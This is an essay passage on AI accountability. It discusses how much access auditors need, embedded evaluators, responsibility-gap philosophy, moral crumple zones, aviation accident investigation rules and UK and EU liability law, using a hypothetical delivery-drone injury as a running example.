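*AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) examines what audits by regulators, law firms, journalists, academics and others achieved, and reports that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted. An accurate finding may change nothing if nobody with power over the company acts on it. Bovens makes the same point about publishing a flight log.

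### What access allows an auditor to find

Suppose the e-mail agent wrongly discloses customer data in one task out of 10,000. An auditor who can only send it test tasks and read the results has about a 10% chance of seeing the fault in 1,000 tests, and would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance. The company's log of a million real tasks would contain about 100 cases. The auditor would still have to recognise them, but could search for e-mails that contain account numbers. With access to the model's internals, the auditor could look directly for inputs that cause a disclosure.

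Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testing only a model's outputs is not enough for a serious audit. Access to the model's weights and internal calculations lets auditors use stronger attacks, study how the model reaches an answer and retrain a copy to reveal hidden abilities. They also want auditors to see material outside the model, including training data, documentation and the company's own test results. Investigations of real failures support this, as when investigators used the 737 MAX's design documents to explain what they could not learn from the flight recorder.

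No log of the agents' actions would show why OpenAI staff let the evaluation continue in May. Finding out would require interviewing the people involved or reading their messages from the time.

### Secrecy, security and cost

Companies have reasons to limit access to their models. A model's weights may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. Each additional person with access makes a leak more likely, and losing a model that can break into other companies' systems is more dangerous than losing an ordinary trade secret.

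Security is a stronger reason not to hand over the weights than not to let auditors work with them. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors run their tests through a restricted interface, or on the company's premises on machines they can't copy from. METR's investigators worked in OpenAI's offices. For logs, Bindschaedler and colleagues give each entry a separate key, so a company could show an auditor three e-mails without revealing the rest. Someone other than the company would have to choose which three.

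Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to keep an auditor out, because accountants and drug regulators routinely see commercial secrets under a duty of confidence. It is a better reason to limit what the auditor publishes, but the auditor can easily lose its independence if the company decides which passages are secret, because the company can then also remove embarrassing ones. A third party could settle disputes over what is secret, and the auditor could at least say where it removed something and whether this affected its conclusions, as METR did.

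Cost is a more serious objection. METR's investigators were examining one incident and still had to leave most of their reading to AI assistants that made mistakes. A yearly audit of a frontier developer would cover far more. A company with billions in revenue could easily pay the fee, but would probably have more trouble finding auditors who understand the systems and don't already work for the developers. A small drone operator could find plenty of aviation auditors but might not be able to afford an examination of a neural network that it bought from someone else. It would make more sense to audit the network once, at the manufacturer, and let every operator rely on the result.

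*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out how third parties could assess the safety and security practices of leading AI companies. It allows for audits of different depths by proposing four levels of assurance, from limited outside tests like those companies already commission to checks strong enough to support an international treaty. These levels would also let readers see how little a shallow audit had established, since a developer can truthfully announce that it has passed an independent audit even if the auditor only spent a weekend testing its chatbot.

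### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The White House accord followed 17 days later and extended a promise of outside auditing to more companies, though an external auditor need not work inside the company and may visit only once a year.

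The main advantage of an embedded evaluator is that they can ask questions sooner. METR arrived weeks after the Hugging Face attack with an agreed list of questions, and by then nobody could run the model. In late May, when the model still ran and staff could still stop the evaluation, someone already on site could have asked why it was continuing.

Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to see things as the staff do, and they depend on the company for the next month's access. This dependence can affect even a short, unpaid visit: METR admitted that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging future invitations. US bank supervisors also station examiners inside the largest banks, but the law gives those examiners the right to be there and lets their agencies impose penalties. An AI company that has only made a pledge can withdraw it, most easily just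 after the evaluator has found something serious.

The agreements with the evaluators will therefore matter more than the announcements. An evaluator would be in a much stronger position if someone other than the developer chose and paid it, if it could pick its own samples from the logs, and if it could go to a regulator without asking the developer first. Illinois's annual audits would at least require a developer to give an auditor access again the following year, even after a bad report.

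## Why can a complete record still leave nobody answerable?

Suppose the drone company withholds nothing. An independent auditor has read the whole log, and the monitor worked as its designers intended. According to the log, a motor failed, the network labelled the grass "clear" with 97% confidence, the drone stayed within every limit the monitor checked, and the supervisor's notice went out after the descent had begun. The cyclist now knows what happened and asks who answers for it. Five candidates each have a reply that fits the log:

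- The manufacturer built the drone to its approved specification.
- The supplier of the network delivered the accuracy in its contract and did not decide how the drone would use it.
- The operator bought an approved drone, maintained it and followed the manual.
- The remote supervisor learned of the landing too late to change it.
- The regulator approved the design on the evidence it had at the time.

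All five replies can be true at once. Philosophers disagree about whether this means that nobody is responsible or that several people are.

### Matthias's argument for a gap

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, who argues roughly as follows:

1. **Control.** It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
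2. **Foresight.** An ordinary machine's manual gives the operator this control by stating how the machine will behave. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is.
3. **Learning after release.** A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
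4. **Supervision.** A person can't make up for this by watching if the machine reacts faster or has better information.
5. **Conclusion.** For some of the machine's actions, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

Matthias adds that society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive, who misses an important meeting, waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The lift learns by trial and error, so its maker has to allow some errors and can't remove this one in advance.

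He is less troubled by a technician on Earth who loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. He gives little reason why society could not treat the lift's error the same way.

The argument only partly fits the delivery drone. If engineers made no changes to its network after release, the argument's third step fails, because the manufacturer could have tested the exact version that chose the grass. But foresight is still a problem, since nobody can list all the images that the network will get wrong.

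### Is it enough to foresee the risk?

An obvious reply, which *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024) attributes to the philosophers Himmelreich and Johnson, is that somebody chose to use a machine they knew to be unpredictable. Suppose tests showed that the network wrongly clears an occupied landing place in one emergency landing out of 10,000, and the manufacturer expects its fleet to make 50,000 such landings. The manufacturer could have foreseen about five people in this cyclist's position, though not this particular cyclist.

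Matthias rejects statistics of this kind in a footnote, because a particular machine can still fail even if the average is good. This rejection seems hasty, since we blame a driver who speeds past a school for taking the risk, even though the driver doesn't know which child might step out. The statistics do change what the manufacturer has to answer for, which becomes its decision to accept five injuries. If every alternative would have injured more people, that decision may have been right, and the manufacturer would give the cyclist a justification rather than an admission of fault.

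When a bridge collapses although everyone took reasonable precautions, society accepts that nobody is to blame. According to *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021), Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if its makers keep failures as rare as technology allows and minimise the risk to each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this leaves engineers to decide what is feasible, and so to judge their own work. They point out that courts in medical negligence cases have been moving away from relying only on the opinion of other doctors.

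In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, restates Tigard's argument as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to a human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and machines are not fit to be responsible either, nobody is a proper target for blame, and the demand to hold someone responsible is mistaken.

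The second half of the dilemma is hard to accept on the cyclist's behalf. Matthias complained that people reasonably want someone to answer and nobody suitable exists, and calling their demand mistaken comes close to redescribing the same situation. Tigard argues, more practically, that responsibility takes many forms. According to Vallor and Vierkant, he notes that we already hold people accountable for dogs that bite unpredictably, and that we can demand that a system do better in future. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, he observes that such demands make sense only if the target can hear, understand and respond to them, and that we adjust them when it can't. For the drone, that probably means addressing them to the company that can retrain the network.

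A more radical proposal, which Danaher attributes to Christian List, is to treat some AI systems as responsible in their own right, much as the law treats companies. This would help the cyclist only if the drone's software had assets or insurance.

Danaher thinks we should welcome some responsibility gaps. In a tragic choice, every option sacrifices something important, and leaving the choice to a machine can spare a person the burden of having made it. This might apply to Khan and Yairi's aircraft, which had to choose between the field and the lake. It applies less well to the delivery drone, which could have landed somewhere else if it had detected the cyclist.

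### Four different gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that "responsibility gap" covers at least four problems, and that Matthias describes only one of them, the gap in culpability. The two right-hand columns of the table apply their distinctions to the drone.

| Gap | What is missing | In the drone case | Would a perfect log close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Culpability** | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care | No, it might confirm that nobody was careless |
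| **Moral accountability** | People who can explain their part to others | Engineers can't say why the network missed the cyclist | Partly |
| **Public accountability** | Officials who can explain a public decision | The regulator relied on tests that it can't explain | Only with records of the approval |
| **Active responsibility** | People who see it as their job to prevent harm, and can do it | Manufacturer and supplier each assumed that the other had tested cycle paths | No, the failure came before the flight |

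They regard explainable AI as neither sufficient nor necessary for closing these gaps. An explanation may come only after the harm and reach only a few experts. But a military commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon can be culpable for the deaths it causes, even if nobody can explain what the weapon did.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose "meaningful human control", which includes a condition called tracing. For every relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what the system can and can't do, and know that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. The drone company could ask before the first flight who that person is for emergency landings. The supervisor may know that people will expect answers from her but know little about the network, while the engineer who trained the network may never have considered having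 to answer to someone like the cyclist. If nobody meets both requirements, the responsibility gap existed before the motor failed. They present the approach as a sketch that needs further work.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two concepts, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". A perfect log can reduce uncertainty about who did what, but it can't give anyone control they lacked at the time.

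### The problem of many hands

A gap in responsibility can also appear without a learning machine. The political scientist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 about the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he notes that when banks fail or oil spills, people naturally look for individuals to blame.

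Suppose the network supplier, the manufacturer, the operator and the regulator each leave the risk twice as high as they could have made it at a reasonable cost. For example, the supplier trains on too few pictures of cyclists, and the operator plans routes over busier ground. If these increases multiply, the total risk is 16 times as high as it needed to be. But each of the four could at most have halved it alone, and each can blame the other three.

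Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, draws the opposite conclusion from the number of people involved. He argues that the problem is an abundance of responsibility, because everyone who helped cause a harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it, even if they did nothing wrong. His model case is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver may deserve no blame, but it would be appalling if he told the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what he did, even if it is only that he took every care and could not prevent the accident.

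Kiener imagines a self-driving car whose software speeds up when it mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. The owner has fitted tyres with less grip in the wet, and the car skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener argues that the software's designer and the owner must each answer for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others are also responsible.

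The same reasoning would oblige at least the drone's manufacturer, network supplier and operator to answer to the cyclist, and none of them could refuse because others were involved. But Kiener separates answering from blame and compensation. The cyclist could therefore receive three honest explanations without anyone facing the consequences that accountability requires in Bovens's sense.

Vallor and Vierkant attribute the problem to a "vulnerability gap". They note that people, too, often lack full knowledge and control of their own actions. Hunger, tiredness and hidden biases influence people's decisions, and people may invent reasons for them afterwards. Holding people responsible can still be worthwhile because it teaches them to act better, but this depends on each side being open to the other's reactions. Software feels nothing when someone it has harmed is angry, and the people who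 could change the software are often shielded from that anger because their organisation separates them from those it harms.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

The remote supervisor has less protection, since her name is in the log. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) analyses several well-known accidents and their press coverage to show how blame can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone, according to an account of her work by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. This can happen by accident or on purpose.

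Suppose the notice reaches the supervisor six seconds before the drone lands. She needs two seconds to find the right drone among the ten on her screen, two more to understand the picture, and one for her command to reach the drone. That leaves her one second to find a better landing place for a drone with a faulty motor. The log might contain only "supervisor notified" and "notice acknowledged", which would look like consent. To judge her fairly, an investigator would also need to know what she could still have changed, and whether other supervisors managed to intervene in time when the company tested them.

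An operator who takes the blame is not always in a crumple zone. If the supervisor had left her desk, for example, she would be at fault for something she controlled. The Uber operator in Tempe is a mixed case. She was looking away from the road, but her employer had designed the task and removed the second operator.

### Investigations that do not assign blame

In aviation, a good record may also not lead to accountability because international rules separate accident investigation from blame. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, maintained by the UN's aviation agency ICAO, sets the standards for these investigations. Their sole purpose is to prevent accidents, and investigators do not apportion blame or liability. States must also restrict the use of certain records for purposes other than the investigation, including cockpit voice recordings, airborne image recordings,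 witness statements and investigators' analysis. A designated authority may release them for other purposes only if it decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations.

The main argument for these limits is that they encourage candour. If the supervisor expects a prosecutor to read her statement, she may say as little as possible or wait for a lawyer. Investigators could then miss that supervisors routinely acknowledge notices without reading them, and the same thing could happen at every other company that uses the drone. Learning this quickly benefits far more people than punishing one employee does.

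This arrangement puts the cyclist at a disadvantage. The people best able to explain the accident work for an investigation that will not determine fault. The manufacturer's experts may serve as technical advisers, so the company can learn a great deal about the evidence while the victim waits for the report. Police, regulators and courts can still assign blame, but Annex 13 requires their proceedings to be separate from the safety investigation. Those proceedings may require repeating expensive technical work, which an injured person may be unable to pay for.

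The candour argument is much stronger for people than for machines, because a pilot may stop talking if someone uses the recording against her, while fear of a lawsuit doesn't change a neural network's output. It would therefore make sense to protect what the supervisor tells investigators but give courts the drone's sensor data and network output. The law would also have to fix what the drone must record, since a manufacturer that expects those data to help its opponents might record less. It is also unclear how far Annex 13's protection of airborne image recordings, which suits cockpit cameras, should cover pictures of the ground from a drone with no crew.

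### Naming the responsible company in advance

Legislators can avoid some of these disputes by deciding who answers before anything goes wrong. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for self-driving road vehicles. To get a vehicle authorised, a company must become its "authorised self-driving entity" and ensure that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. The person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. A licensed operator is responsible for overseeing journeys without a user-in-charge.

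Regulators can fine these companies and order them to correct problems or compensate people. Withholding safety information can be a crime, and the offence is more serious if it leads to death or serious injury. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, while a regulator can still penalise a named company. In 2025 the UK government said it aimed to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027.

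The Act does not apply to drones. If it did, the manufacturer would probably answer for how the drone chose its landing place, and the operator for how it supervised the flight. The cyclist would know which companies the regulator should question, and it would be harder to make the supervisor take the blame for others. But under the Act, a user-in-charge becomes responsible again if the vehicle signals them to take over and the time allowed runs out. If regulators allowed six seconds for a drone, the supervisor would face the same problem again.

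Even then, someone would have to decide whether the landing was good enough. The Act's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The equivalent for a drone would be a careful and competent pilot, but it is not obvious how well such a pilot would land a drone with a broken motor.

Victims can be compensated before anyone establishes who was at fault. Under the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The Civil Aviation Act 1982 makes an aircraft's owner liable for injuries on the ground without proof of negligence. If that law covers the delivery drone, the cyclist could claim from its owner without understanding the neural network.

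### What the EU's new liability rules add

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The injured cyclist could sue the drone's manufacturer, and also the network's supplier if the network was defective. She could claim the full amount from either. She would have to prove that the product was defective and caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless.

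The directive also weakens the excuse in Matthias's third step. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. A manufacturer can remain liable for defects that arise from software updates or learning under its control.

A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. This gives a manufacturer a strong reason to keep and produce its logs. But the company in this example has disclosed everything, so the presumption does not apply. The cyclist must use the complete log to show that the drone was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and one missed person in 10,000 landings may not prove it.

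If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, a separate presumption means she need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer can still rebut that presumption. In some countries it may also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

The directive largely does not cover the drone's operator unless the operator substantially modified the product. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have filled part of this gap by making it easier to prove a causal link when someone's fault involved an AI system. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A claim that the operator planned a careless route therefore still depends on national law. The product rules would not help much with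 the e-mail agent, since they cover injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not a breach of privacy by itself.

| Legal answer | Who would answer for the drone | What it settles | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annex 13 investigation** | Nobody, by design | Causes and safety lessons | Blame, penalties and compensation |
| **UK Automated Vehicles Act, if extended to drones** | The authorised company and the licensed operator | Whom the regulator questions and penalises | Whether the landing was good enough |
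| **EU Product Liability Directive** | Manufacturer and supplier of a defective component | Who pays if there was a defect | Operator's conduct, and whether a rare error is a defect |
| **AI Liability Directive (withdrawn)** | Whoever was at fault, including the operator | Would have eased proof of causation | Who was at fault |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that deciding who pays does not settle who is responsible, and that a rich company may simply treat compensation as a cost. Suppose a better network would cost the manufacturer €3 million and prevent all five expected injuries, for which courts would award €200,000 each. Paying the victims would be €2 million cheaper. Some economists would defend choosing to pay, as long as €200,000 covers the harm, because liability is meant to make companies compare the cost of an injury with the cost of preventing it. The cyclist may reasonably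 want to hear from the person who made the comparison. If the company settles before a court orders disclosure, it will pay her without anyone having to explain the decision to her.
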